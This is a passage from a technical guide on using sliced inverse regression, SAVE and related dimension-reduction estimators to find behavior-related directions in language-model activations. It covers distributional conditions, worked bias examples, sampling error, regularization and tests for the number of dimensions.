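| Likelihood-acquired directions | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.053 | 0.010 |

Only the likelihood method finds all four and ranks the weak shift above the weak difference in spread. Its drawback is that there is no formula for the best subspace, so it needs a numerical search, which can stop at a local optimum. Cook and Forzani start the search from the SAVE or directional regression estimate, whichever has the higher likelihood.

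In May 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed two families of estimators that avoid slicing. Both weight pairs of observations by how similar their labels are, but one compares means and the other compares second moments. For a binary label, the weights reduce to a constant factor. The mean version then returns the SIR direction, and the second-moment version spans the same subspace as principal Hessian directions, so it also misses the balanced one-sided behavior.

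The new estimators are more useful for graded scores, especially ones with outliers. Liu and colleagues tested them on 625 observations of an outcome that depended symmetrically on two of 20 dimensions. On an error scale from 0 to 2, SIR had an error of 1.89, SAVE 0.49 and the best second-moment version of the new estimators 0.40. When they added noise with frequent extreme values, SAVE's error rose to 0.75 and the new estimator's to 0.59. They did not include directional regression in the comparison.

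## Checking the linearity and constant variance conditions

SIR, SAVE and directional regression recover directions in the central subspace $S$ only if the activations have a suitable distribution. If they don't, the estimate is biased no matter how many prompts the researcher collects.

### Which distributions qualify

A distribution is *elliptical* if its contours of equal density are ellipsoids around a common center. Whitening turns the ellipsoids into spheres. For any given $z_1$, the values $z_2$ and $-z_2$ are then equally likely, so the average of $z_2$ is zero and linearity holds. Conversely, Leeb (2013) explains in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* that only elliptical distributions satisfy linearity for every direction. If such a distribution also has constant variance for even one direction, it is Gaussian.

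The multivariate $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom is elliptical but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In its standard form,

$$\operatorname{Var}(h_2\mid h_1)=\frac{5+h_1^2}{4},$$

which is 1.25 when $h_1$ is 0 and 3.5 when $h_1$ is 3. Linearity holds and constant variance fails.

The estimators need the conditions only for $S$, so vectors with independent entries also satisfy them, however skewed the entries are, if a few coordinate axes span $S$. But nobody knows $S$ in advance, and Li and Dong (2009), in *Dimension reduction for nonelliptically distributed predictors*, conclude that users of these methods in effect assume an elliptical distribution for SIR and a Gaussian one for SAVE and directional regression. For SIR, constant variance only simplifies the distribution of the test statistic, according to *Testing predictor contributions in sufficient dimension reduction*.

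### A curve that misleads SIR

Let $h_1$ be standard normal, let $h_2=h_1^2-1$, and let the behavior be present when $h_1$ exceeds 1. The behavior depends only on $h_1$, so $S$ is the line spanned by $(1,0)$. The two entries are uncorrelated, but the average of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is quadratic in $h_1$, so the linearity condition fails.

Among prompts with the behavior, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both average 1.525. Since $h_2$ has variance 2,

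$$\delta\approx(1.81,\ 1.81),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta\approx(1.81,\ 0.91).$$

The angle to the true direction is 45 degrees for the mean difference and 26.6 degrees for the SIR direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes shifts due to correlation, but the shift in $h_2$ comes from the curve.

The size of the error depends on the label. If the behavior appears when $h_1$ exceeds some other threshold $c$, then $\delta$ is proportional to $(1,c)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to $(1,c/2)$. At $c=0$ both directions are exactly right, even though the parabola is still there. In this example, both errors grow as $c$ rises above 0 and the behavior becomes rarer. At $c=2$, where 2.3% of prompts show the behavior, the error is 63 degrees for $\delta$ and 45 degrees for $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

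### A changing spread that misleads SAVE

Now let $h_2=|h_1|\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal and independent of $h_1$, and let the behavior be present when $|h_1|$ exceeds 0.6745. The mean of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is always zero, so linearity holds. Both entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the data are already white. But the variance of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is $h_1^2$, which is not constant.

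As in the earlier example of a behavior at both extremes, the behavior depends only on $h_1$, whose variance is 1.857 with the behavior and 0.143 without it. The variance of $h_2$ in each group equals the average of $h_1^2$ in that group, so $h_2$ has the same two variances. SAVE therefore gives the irrelevant $h_2$ the same eigenvalue as $h_1$, 0.735, and directional regression gives both 1.47. All directions in the plane tie, so a researcher who keeps one gets a mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ determined by sampling noise.

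### Why high dimension is no guarantee

Statisticians have some reason to worry less about linearity in high dimensions. *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data* (Hall and Li, 1993) shows that, for most directions $\beta$ in high-dimensional whitened data, the average along every other direction is nearly linear in the score $\beta^\top z$. Leeb proved the corresponding result for the variance, and *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2014) extends both results from one direction $\beta$ to several.

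"Most" means most directions drawn uniformly at random, and the directions a trained model uses are not random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given axis, so that axis contributes about 1/4,096 of the variance of the score. If a parabola occupies two axes, it has little effect on the score along a random direction. But a direction that later layers read may lie mostly in the parabola's plane, because training shaped both the activations and the layers that use them. Steinberger and Leeb note that their method cannot handle one fixed subspace combined with one fixed distribution, which is the case for anyone studying a particular model.

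Their explicit error bound is also too loose to be useful here. It bounds the probability of a given departure from linearity by a sum that includes a term proportional to the number of directions divided by $\log d$. With the most favorable constants the theorem allows, that term alone is about 2.3 for a single direction and $d=4{,}096$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until $d$ reaches roughly 190 million. Stronger assumptions about the tails would tighten it a great deal, but one would then have to check those assumptions.

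### How Gaussian activations are

Individual coordinates of activations look fairly close to normally distributed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured single neurons in a Llama model on texts that share a concept, and found an average skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, which are the Gaussian values. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes hidden states as mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. A stricter test in *RDQ* (2026) rejected normality in all but five or six of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B. These findings are compatible, because with enough data such a test rejects normality even when the departure from it is trivial.

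Plots of pairs of coordinates cannot settle whether linearity holds, because linearity concerns several coordinates jointly. For example, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be independent standard normals and $h_3=h_1h_2$. The average of $h_3$ is zero given any value of $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone, but given $h_1+h_2=t$ it is $(t^2-2)/4$, which is not linear in $t$. If the behavior depends on $h_1+h_2$, linearity fails and these plots will not show it.

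### Topic clusters

Prompts on different topics may produce separate clouds of activations. Suppose half the prompts produce activations centered at $(2,2)$ and the other half at $(-2,-2)$, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each entry. Let the behavior be present when $h_1$ is positive, whatever the topic. The average of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is

$$E[h_2\mid h_1]=2\tanh(2h_1),$$

an S-shaped curve that jumps from one cluster's center to the other's. The overall covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, and the covariance correction assumes a straight line where there is a step. The mean difference is 43 degrees from the true direction, and SIR only reduces the error to 31 degrees.

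The bias here comes entirely from the shape of the data. Topic is not a confounder, because it adds no information about the behavior once we know $h_1$. There is little evidence that real activations form such clusters. *RDQ* shows a two-peaked distribution at layer 23 of LLaMA-3-8B, as two clusters would produce, but does not establish what separates the peaks.

### Curved representations

The evidence for curves is better. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) projected activations from layer 8 of Mistral-7B onto principal components. The days of the week and the months each formed a ring, and ages lay along a curve. The model evidently uses these shapes, since moving an activation around the ring of months changed the model's probabilities for month names, and moving along the age curve favored "senior" over "child".

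The age curve has the kind of shape that biased SIR in the parabola example. If the activations are instead spread evenly around a circle, linearity holds, because the average of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is zero by symmetry. But the variance of $h_2$ given $h_1$ shrinks from the middle of the circle to its edges, so constant variance fails. SIR's guarantee therefore still applies, but those for SAVE and directional regression don't. If the prompts mention only January to June, the activations form an arc and linearity fails too.

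### Coordinates of extreme size

Some models produce *massive activations*, very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in the middle layers of ten models and found that between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance lay along a single principal component.

For example, suppose 100 prompts have a behavior and 100 don't. The behavior shifts $h_1$ by 1, and $h_1$ has variance 1 within each group. The entry $h_2$ is unrelated to the behavior, but it equals 1,000 on two prompts in one group and one prompt in the other, and 0 on the rest. Ignoring chance correlations, the mean difference is $(1,10)$, which is 84 degrees away from the $h_1$ axis because one group has one extra prompt with a large $h_2$. SIR divides by the variance of $h_2$, which is very large,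 so it is off by less than a tenth of a degree. SAVE compares the variances of the two groups, and the extra prompt doubles the variance of $h_2$ in one group relative to the other. Its eigenvalues are 0.108 for $h_2$ and 0.04 for $h_1$, so it ranks $h_2$ first.

SIR's advantage can disappear when the researcher adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. If 99.9% of the variance lies in one direction, the average variance across all dimensions is about 1,000 times the average across the remaining directions. Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors used a $\lambda$ of about one to three times this overall average. In a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, that $\lambda$ would be much larger than the variance in the other directions, so within them SIR would give something close to the mean difference.

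Researchers usually record the last token, so they may avoid the problem unintentionally. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first token position, the dominant component's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Activations of different lengths

The results about random directions assume that activations have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal to each other, according to the summary of Diaconis and Freedman's original theorem in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008). *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) covers the case where only the lengths vary. Most projections then look like a mixture of Gaussians with the same center but different variances. Such a mixture is elliptical but not Gaussian, so constant variance fails even along random directions.

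For example, let half the activations have variance 0.5 in every direction and the other half 1.5, so that the second half are about 1.7 times as long. Let the behavior be present when $|h_1|$ exceeds its median, 0.615. Long activations are more likely to meet this condition, so the group with the behavior contains more of them. Every other coordinate then has variance 1.116 in that group and 0.884 in the other. SAVE gives $h_1$ an eigenvalue of 0.78, but it also gives each of the thousands of irrelevant directions 0.013 instead of the correct value, zero. That is more than the 0.01 it gave the weak mean shift with a SIR eigenvalue of 0.1.

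Mardia's kurtosis measures how much lengths vary in whitened data. Its excess over the Gaussian value is the extra variance of the squared length, relative to its mean, and is about 0.25 in the example. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 0.28 to 0.49 for the image features fed to multimodal models and 0.07 to 0.13 for language models' input embeddings. The example is therefore not extreme, although neither range describes a middle layer. There seem to be no published measurements of activation length by behavior label.

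If the behavior depends on the activation's length, $S$ is the entire space and no small subspace can capture the behavior, because length depends on every component of the activation.

### Checks

Since $S$ is unknown, a researcher has to check the conditions for the estimated directions. The simplest check is to plot another whitened coordinate against the score $\hat\beta^\top h$. This coordinate should be chosen deliberately rather than at random because, as Dümbgen and Zerial warn, most projections look normal even when the data have structure. Better candidates are the leading principal components, directions that separate topics, and the direction whose conditional mean given the score is most nonlinear. Leeb recommends Li's method for estimating this last direction. A search over thousands of dimensions will find some curvature even in pure noise, so the plot should use prompts that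 were not used in the search.

A residual plot makes departures from these conditions easier to see. It shows the residuals from a straight-line fit of the vertical coordinate on the score, plotted against the score. A bend means that linearity fails. A band that widens or narrows means that the variance is not constant. In the example with $h_2=|h_1|\varepsilon$, the band looks like a bow tie.

One can also formally test whether the variance is constant by regressing the squared residuals on the score and its square. The squared term is needed because in the bow-tie example, the coefficient on $h_1^2$ is 1 and the coefficient on $h_1$ is 0, so a test with only the linear term would miss the change in variance. Testing 4,096 coordinates at the 5% level produces about 205 false alarms even if the variance is constant in all of them, so the threshold must be stricter.

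One can check lengths by whitening the activations, removing the estimated subspace, and comparing the average squared length of the remainder in the two groups. In the example with two lengths, this average would be about 26% larger in the group with the behavior. Because the comparison pools thousands of coordinates, it can detect a difference too small to see in any one of them.

These checks show departures from the conditions but not how much they affect the estimate. To measure that, we can choose a direction $\beta$, give real activations artificial labels based on whether $\beta^\top h$ exceeds a threshold, run the estimator, and measure the angle between the estimated direction and $\beta$. We can then do the same with simulated Gaussian activations that have the same covariance and sample size. Any extra error on the real activations comes from their distribution. The result holds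 only for the directions and thresholds tried, so it makes sense to include the direction estimated from the real behavior labels and a threshold that matches the behavior's actual frequency.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to choose the prompts carefully. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) notes that data collection can be designed to avoid blatant departures from an elliptical shape. For a language model, this could mean using prompts that share one topic and one template. The estimate then applies only to that kind of prompt, and the behavior may depend on other directions on other prompts.

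Estimating within each topic, which corrects for confounding, also corrects the bias from topic clusters. In the two-topic example, $h_2$ is independent of $h_1$ within each topic, so even the plain mean difference is exactly right. But only 2.3% of prompts in each topic fall in the rarer group, so 1,000 prompts per topic include only about 23 from that group. The clusters must also be defined by the topic or the activations, not by the behavior label.

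If lengths are the problem, one can divide each whitened activation by its length. Luo, Wang and Tsai (2009) apply SIR, SAVE and directional regression to data normalized this way in *Contour projected dimension reduction*. In their simulations, all three methods became more accurate when the predictors were elliptical with heavy tails. They also prove that normalizing doesn't change the central subspace if that subspace has fewer than half as many dimensions as the data. The subspaces for most behaviors one would want to steer are well below this limit. However, normalizing removes any effect of length. For example, if the outcome is the squared length plus noise, no direction predicts it after normalization. Normalizing also doesn't straighten curves or merge clusters in the data.

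A more specific remedy for extreme coordinates is to drop the first token position or project out the dominant component before estimating. Delisle and Tan projected out the component when training sparse autoencoders and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Although this evidence comes from a different method, it suggests that the component was making the estimates unstable. Projecting out the component also removes any part of the behavior that lies along it.

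Statisticians often transform each predictor separately until it looks normal. Li and Dong object that this adjusts the coordinates one at a time, but the linearity condition concerns combinations of them. In the example with $h_3=h_1h_2$, transforming each of the three entries would not remove the dependence of $h_3$ on the other two. Transformation also complicates steering, because a straight line in the transformed coordinates is generally a curve in the original ones, so the result is no longer a single vector that one can add to an activation.

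Reweighting changes how much each prompt counts and leaves the coordinates alone. Weisberg's *dr.weights* describes a procedure that draws random vectors from a Gaussian with the data's mean and covariance, assigns each draw to the nearest observation, and weights each observation by its share of the draws. Because the weights depend only on $h$, they do not change the probability of the behavior given $h$, so $S$ stays the same as long as no region loses all its weight.

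This procedure fails in thousands of dimensions. In the earlier example with two activation lengths, if $d=4{,}096$, the squared distance from a random draw is about 6,100 for a short activation and 10,200 for a long one, with chance variation of only one or two hundred. Practically every draw is therefore nearest to a short activation, and the long ones get zero weight. Reweighting is realistic only after some other method has reduced the activations to a handful of dimensions, and that method might already have discarded the relevant dimensions.

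Semiparametric estimators drop linearity altogether. The argument for SIR starts from an equation that holds for any distribution,

$$E[h\mid Y]=E\bigl[\,E[h\mid B^\top h]\,\bigm|\,Y\,\bigr],$$

and uses linearity only to replace the inner average with a straight line. Li and Dong instead allow that average to be a curve and search for the smallest subspace that satisfies the equation. They prove that this subspace always lies in $S$. In the parabola example, with $B=(1,0)^\top$, the inner average is $(h_1,\ h_1^2-1)$. Averaging it over the prompts with the behavior gives $(1.525, 1.525)$, which matches the observed mean, whereas a straight line would give $(1.525, 0)$. The cost is a numerical search over subspaces instead of an eigenvector calculation, plus a choice of which curves to allow. Their estimators use slice means, so they still miss behaviors that appear equally on both sides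 of the center.

*Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (Tian, 2026) avoids both the linearity condition and matrix inversion by averaging the product of the label and $-\nabla\log p(h)$, where $p$ is the density of the activations. For Gaussian activations, $-\nabla\log p(h)$ is $\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$ and the method returns the SIR direction. For other distributions, the method requires estimating the gradient of the log density, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions. Unlabeled activations help with this, and running the language model on more text produces more of them. A single label still yields only one direction, so finding a larger subspace requires several labels that depend on the subspace in different ways. The alternative is an estimator that uses the gradient of the behavior, which needs neither linearity nor constant variance.

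## Estimating with few prompts and choosing the number of dimensions

Even when activations meet the linearity and constant variance conditions, SIR, SAVE and directional regression are exact only if the means and covariances they use are exact. Researchers have to estimate these, often from a few hundred prompts when each activation has several thousand entries, and the estimation errors can be larger than the signal.

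### Errors in the mean difference

Each entry of a group's mean has a small sampling error, and across thousands of entries these errors add up. With $n_1$ and $n_0$ prompts in the two groups, the estimate $\hat\delta$ has an expected squared error of

$$E\lVert\hat\delta-\delta\rVert^2=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0)}{n_0},$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the group covariances and the trace adds up the variances of all entries.

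Suppose $d = 4{,}096$, the entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each group has 200 prompts. The expected squared error of $\hat\delta$ is 40.96, so the error is about 6.4 standard deviations long. If the behavior shifts the mean by one standard deviation along one direction, $\hat\delta$ is about 81 degrees from the true $\delta$. Raising the cosine between $\hat\delta$ and $\delta$ to 0.9 would take about 35,000 prompts per group.

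The error also makes $\hat\delta$ too long, about 6.5 instead of 1. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built steering vectors from increasing numbers of examples and found that steering improved even though the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank. This may be because the mean difference is noisier, and therefore longer, when it is estimated from fewer examples.

Adding examples to only one group reduces only one of the two terms. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies vectors that separate a fixed set of concept examples from $N$ random ones. It proves that the variance due to the random examples falls as $1/N$, both for the mean difference and for several classifiers. The error from the concept examples remains. With 50 positive prompts and unlimited negative ones, the error in the example above would still have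 length 9.

### Uneven variances

Mean differences from real models are more accurate than this calculation suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed them for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, whose activations also have 4,096 entries. It compared the vector from all 500 prompt pairs with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviors, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

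These figures are inflated because the subsets are drawn from the full set. Even pure noise would give a cosine of about $\sqrt{100/500}\approx0.45$ with 100 pairs. After correcting for the overlap, a cosine of 0.9 with the full-set vector corresponds to about 0.87 with the vector that unlimited pairs would give. The vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76.

Pairing reduces the noise because both members of a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer. Uneven variances also reduce the error. Suppose the $j$th principal component has variance $1/j$. The trace is then 8.9 instead of 4,096, and 200 prompts per group give an error of length 0.30. The estimate $\hat\delta$ is only about 16 degrees off if the behavior shifts the first component by one standard deviation, but 71 degrees off if it shifts the 100th component by one standard deviation,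 which is only 0.1.

Whitening gives every direction variance 1, so the benefit disappears. The error in the whitened mean difference is about 6.4 again, even if the researcher knows $\Sigma$ exactly. SIR corrects the bias of the mean difference, but its estimate is noisier.

### Errors in the covariances

When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, restricting the analysis to the $n-1$ directions in which $n$ prompts vary makes whitening possible. But then, however the prompts are split into two groups, some direction separates the groups perfectly, so SIR's eigenvalue is 1 whether the labels are real or random.

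Suppose the researcher instead keeps $r$ principal components, with $r$ well below $n$. Random labels then give SIR an average eigenvalue of $r/(n-1)$. SAVE and directional regression also need a covariance matrix for each class, estimated from only $m$ prompts. If the true class covariance is the identity, sampling noise alone spreads the estimated eigenvalues from about

$$\bigl(1-\sqrt{r/m}\bigr)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \bigl(1+\sqrt{r/m}\bigr)^2,$$

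a result from random-matrix theory known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. The table applies these formulas to 500 prompts per class, using the true $\Sigma$ for whitening. The last two rows concern the earlier behavior that appears at both extremes of $h_1$, where the class variances along $h_1$ are 1.857 with the behavior and 0.143 without it.

| | 50 components | 200 components |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the error in the whitened mean difference | 0.45 | 0.89 |
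| Average SIR eigenvalue for random labels | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Class variances that noise alone produces | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.14 to 2.66 |
| Error of the widest direction in the class with the behavior | 28° | 56° |
| Error of the narrowest direction in the class without it | 9° | 22° |

The true variance of 1.857 is just above the noise range with 50 components and well inside it with 200. Sampling also inflates the behavior's largest eigenvalue, to about 2.07 with 50 components and 2.72 with 200, so the behavior's direction can still rank first. But with 200 components, this eigenvalue barely exceeds the noise, and the estimated direction is 56 degrees from the true one.

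The class without the behavior gives a better estimate, because noise rarely produces a variance as small as 0.143. SAVE does not take full advantage of this because it squares each variance's distance from 1, so a variance near 0 contributes at most 1, while a noise variance of 2.66 contributes about 2.8. If $\Sigma$ comes from a separate, larger sample, the directions in which each class varies least are worth checking along with SAVE's combined ranking.

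These ranges don't depend on how uneven the original variances are, because whitening with the true $\Sigma$ equalizes them. Estimating $\Sigma$ from the same 1,000 prompts changes the ranges to about 0.56–1.44 and 0.20–1.80, because the two class covariances must then average to roughly the identity.

For a graded score, the number of slices also matters. SIR can work with two prompts per slice, but SAVE needs a few large slices. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) shows that SAVE does not converge to the right answer if the number of prompts per slice stays fixed as the sample grows.

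### Measuring the distance between subspaces

*Principal angles* are a safer way to compare two estimated subspaces than comparing their basis vectors one by one, which can mislead because each subspace has many bases. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between lines perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. If the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are orthonormal bases of two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $B_1^\top B_2$.

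The *projector distance* combines the angles into one number:

$$\lVert P_1-P_2\rVert_F=\sqrt{2\textstyle\sum_{j}\sin^2\theta_j}\,,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the projection matrices and the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of their difference. It runs from 0 to $\sqrt{2k}$. Some papers report its square, as Li and Wang did, and others divide it by $\sqrt{2k}$ so that it runs from 0 to 1.

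For example, let the true plane be that of the first two axes in three dimensions, and let the estimated plane have the basis $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(-0.4,\,0.3,\,0.866)$. Then

$$B_1^\top B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.4\\0.8&0.3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 1 and 0.5. The principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, so the planes share a line even though no basis vector of one is within 36 degrees of a basis vector of the other. The projector distance is $\sqrt{2\times0.75}\approx1.22$, or 0.61 after dividing by its maximum of 2.

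The agreement between two estimates from separate prompts also indicates their accuracy. If each has cosine $c$ with the true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is about $c^2$. A cosine of 0.76 between them thus suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction they would converge to with more prompts. A bias common to both does not lower their agreement.

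### Principal components and ridge

The simplest remedy is to reduce the activations before running any of the estimators:

1. Compute the principal components of the activations, ignoring the labels.
2. Keep the first $r$ and record each activation's coordinates along them.
3. Run SIR, SAVE or directional regression on these $r$ coordinates.
4. Multiply the resulting directions by the matrix of components to express them in the original $d$ dimensions.

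The risk is the one Cox warned of: if the behavior depends only on a discarded component, no estimator can recover it.

Ridge regularization keeps all the components but adds a constant $\tau$ to the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$, much as Sadeghi and Becker did for their detectors. *Gaussian Regularized Sliced Inverse Regression* (Bernard-Michel, Gardes and Girard, 2011) shows that both remedies amount to prior assumptions about which directions are likely to matter. It adds a third remedy, Tikhonov regularization, based on the assumption that directions with large variance are more likely to matter. For a binary label, each method multiplies the mean difference along a component by a factor that depends on the component's variance. The table shows the factors for three components and $\tau=1$.

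| Variance of the component | Plain SIR | SIR on the first two components | Ridge | Tikhonov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Plain SIR multiplies everything along the narrowest component by 100, including noise. Ridge limits this amplification without discarding the component, so it is safer when the relevant direction may have little variance. However, $\tau$ must suit the variance along the directions of interest, and setting it from the average variance works poorly when one very large component dominates that average.

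Another published method called ridge SIR does not work, because its minimization problem has either no solution or only the solution zero. Bernard-Michel, Gardes and Girard (2011) prove this in *A Note on Sliced Inverse Regression with Regularizations*. The method penalizes the squared length of the direction vector, but the model multiplies that vector by a free coefficient. Making the vector ten times shorter and the coefficient ten times larger therefore leaves the fit unchanged and reduces the penalty a hundredfold.

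Shrinkage estimators replace $\hat\Sigma$ with a weighted average of $\hat\Sigma$ and a multiple of the identity. For SIR, this gives the same directions as ridge. Shrinking the whitened class covariances does not help SAVE, because replacing $V_s$ with $(1-\rho)V_s+\rho I$ in every class multiplies each difference $I-V_s$ by $1-\rho$ and leaves the eigenvectors of SAVE's matrix unchanged.

Unlabeled activations can also improve $\hat\Sigma$, because estimating it requires no labels. If the true covariance is the identity and $d=4{,}096$, noise spreads the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ from 0.64 to 1.45 with 100,000 activations, and from 0.88 to 1.13 with a million. The unlabeled prompts must be of the same kinds as the labeled ones, in the same proportions, or $\hat\Sigma$ will be an estimate of a different covariance. Adding unlabeled activations doesn't reduce the noise in the class means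 and class covariances.

### When SIR converges

Adding prompts may not improve an SIR estimate if the number of dimensions $d$ grows as fast as the number of prompts $n$. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* proves that SIR converges to the true subspace when $d/n$ goes to zero. It also proves that if $d/n$ approaches a positive constant, the expected angle between the estimated and true directions stays above some positive value, at least for a single direction and independent standard normal predictors.

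With identity covariance, the squared error of the mean difference is $2d/m$ for $m$ prompts per class, so doubling both $d$ and $m$ leaves the error unchanged. The positive result also assumes that the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ stay between fixed positive bounds, which poorly describes activations with most of their variance along one component.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the number of relevant directions. In *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, Huang, Tian and Lin (2023) studied why SIR often fails to recover the whole subspace when it has more than about four dimensions. They drew the relationship between predictors and outcome at random from a family of smooth functions. With high probability, SIR's smallest relevant eigenvalue was at most a constant times $e^{-\theta k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the central subspace and $\theta$ is a positive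 constant. The required sample size therefore typically grows at least as fast as $e^{\theta k}kd$. A fine-grained score may in principle reveal nine directions, but a few hundred prompts are unlikely to be enough to find them all.

### Sparse and slicing-free estimators

Estimators can avoid the limit on $d/n$ if only a few activation entries matter. According to *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2017), if a small central subspace involves only $s$ entries, the best achievable squared projector distance is of order $s\log(ed/s)/(n\lambda)$. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest relevant SIR eigenvalue. For $s=10$ and $d=4{,}096$, the numerator is about 70.

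*On consistency and sparsity* proposes diagonal thresholding SIR (DT-SIR), which works as follows:

1. For each entry, compute the variance of its slice means.
2. Generate artificial entries that are pure noise, compute the same variance for them, and keep only the real entries that exceed the largest of these values.
3. Run SIR's eigenvector calculation on the slice means of the entries that remain.
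4. Fill in zeros for the discarded entries and multiply by an estimate of the full $\Sigma^{-1}$.

The last step can bring back an entry that has the same mean in every slice but cancels noise in another entry, like the heartbeat channel described by Haufe and colleagues. However, this step needs a good estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$ in high dimensions, so the method also assumes that each entry is correlated with only a few others.

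One of the paper's simulations had 1,000 correlated Gaussian predictors and an outcome that depended on the sum of three of them. The table gives the projector distance, averaged over 100 runs, for DT-SIR and an earlier sparse version of SIR. The largest possible distance is 1.41.

| Observations | DT-SIR | Earlier sparse SIR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.26 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
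| 3,000 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The earlier method returned a direction perpendicular to the true one until there were more observations than predictors. DT-SIR's estimate was within about 11 degrees of the true direction even with 500 observations. But in a harder simulation with 6,000 predictors, 500 observations and two directions that together involved 20 predictors, the distance between its estimated subspace and the true one was 1.35 out of a possible 2.

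*Sparse Sliced Inverse Regression Via Lasso* (2016) describes Lasso-SIR, which instead turns SIR's leading eigenvectors into artificial outcomes and fits a penalized regression that sets most weights to zero. Xia and colleagues note that Lasso-SIR achieves the best possible rate when the number of dimensions grows more slowly than $n^2$. For a binary label, the artificial outcome takes one value in each group, so Lasso-SIR is equivalent to fitting a sparse linear probe.

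Slicing-free estimators remove the need to choose slices for a graded score. The estimator in *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction* weights pairs of observations by the distance between their outcomes, and also assumes sparsity. With 200 observations of 800 uncorrelated predictors, six of which determined the one relevant direction, its error was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for Lasso-SIR with three slices and 0.60 with ten. The simulations with two relevant directions overstate the method's accuracy, because its numerical search started from the true answer. For a binary label, the estimator's matrix is proportional to $\delta\delta^\top$, so it differs from ordinary SIR only in assuming sparsity.

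Cai and colleagues avoid slices by fitting a flexible regression model and then sampling activations for each value of the outcome. They designed this method for at most a few hundred observations and fewer than 100 dimensions, so a language-model researcher could use it only after reducing the number of dimensions in the activations.

Sparsity is a strong assumption for activations, because a behavior may depend on many entries of the residual stream. Sparsity also depends on the coordinate system, and a direction with one nonzero entry in one system can have thousands in another. Without evidence of sparsity, ridge regularization or principal components are a more cautious choice.

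### Testing the number of dimensions

SIR with a binary label returns at most one direction, so the researcher only has to decide whether that direction is real. With graded scores or second moments, they must also decide how many directions to keep.

Sequential tests start with the hypothesis that the dimension is $k=0$ and increase $k$ until the test no longer rejects the hypothesis. For SIR with Gaussian activations, Li's test statistic is $n$ times the sum of the eigenvalues after the $k$th. If the true dimension is $k$, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(r-k)(H-k-1)$ degrees of freedom, where $H$ is the number of slices. With $n=400$ prompts, $r=50$ components and a binary label ($H=2$), the only nonzero eigenvalue must exceed about 0.17 to be significant at the 5% level.

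A statistically significant direction can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.1 and the groups are equal in size. The sample eigenvalue then averages about 0.21, which is significant, but the estimated direction is about 48 degrees off in whitened coordinates, even if the researcher knows $\Sigma$.

Simulation is an alternative when no formula is available. *Minimum Average Deviance Estimation for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2016) tests $k$ dimensions against $k+1$ by generating new outcomes from the fitted $k$-dimensional model and refitting both models. Repeating this shows how much an unnecessary dimension improves the fit.

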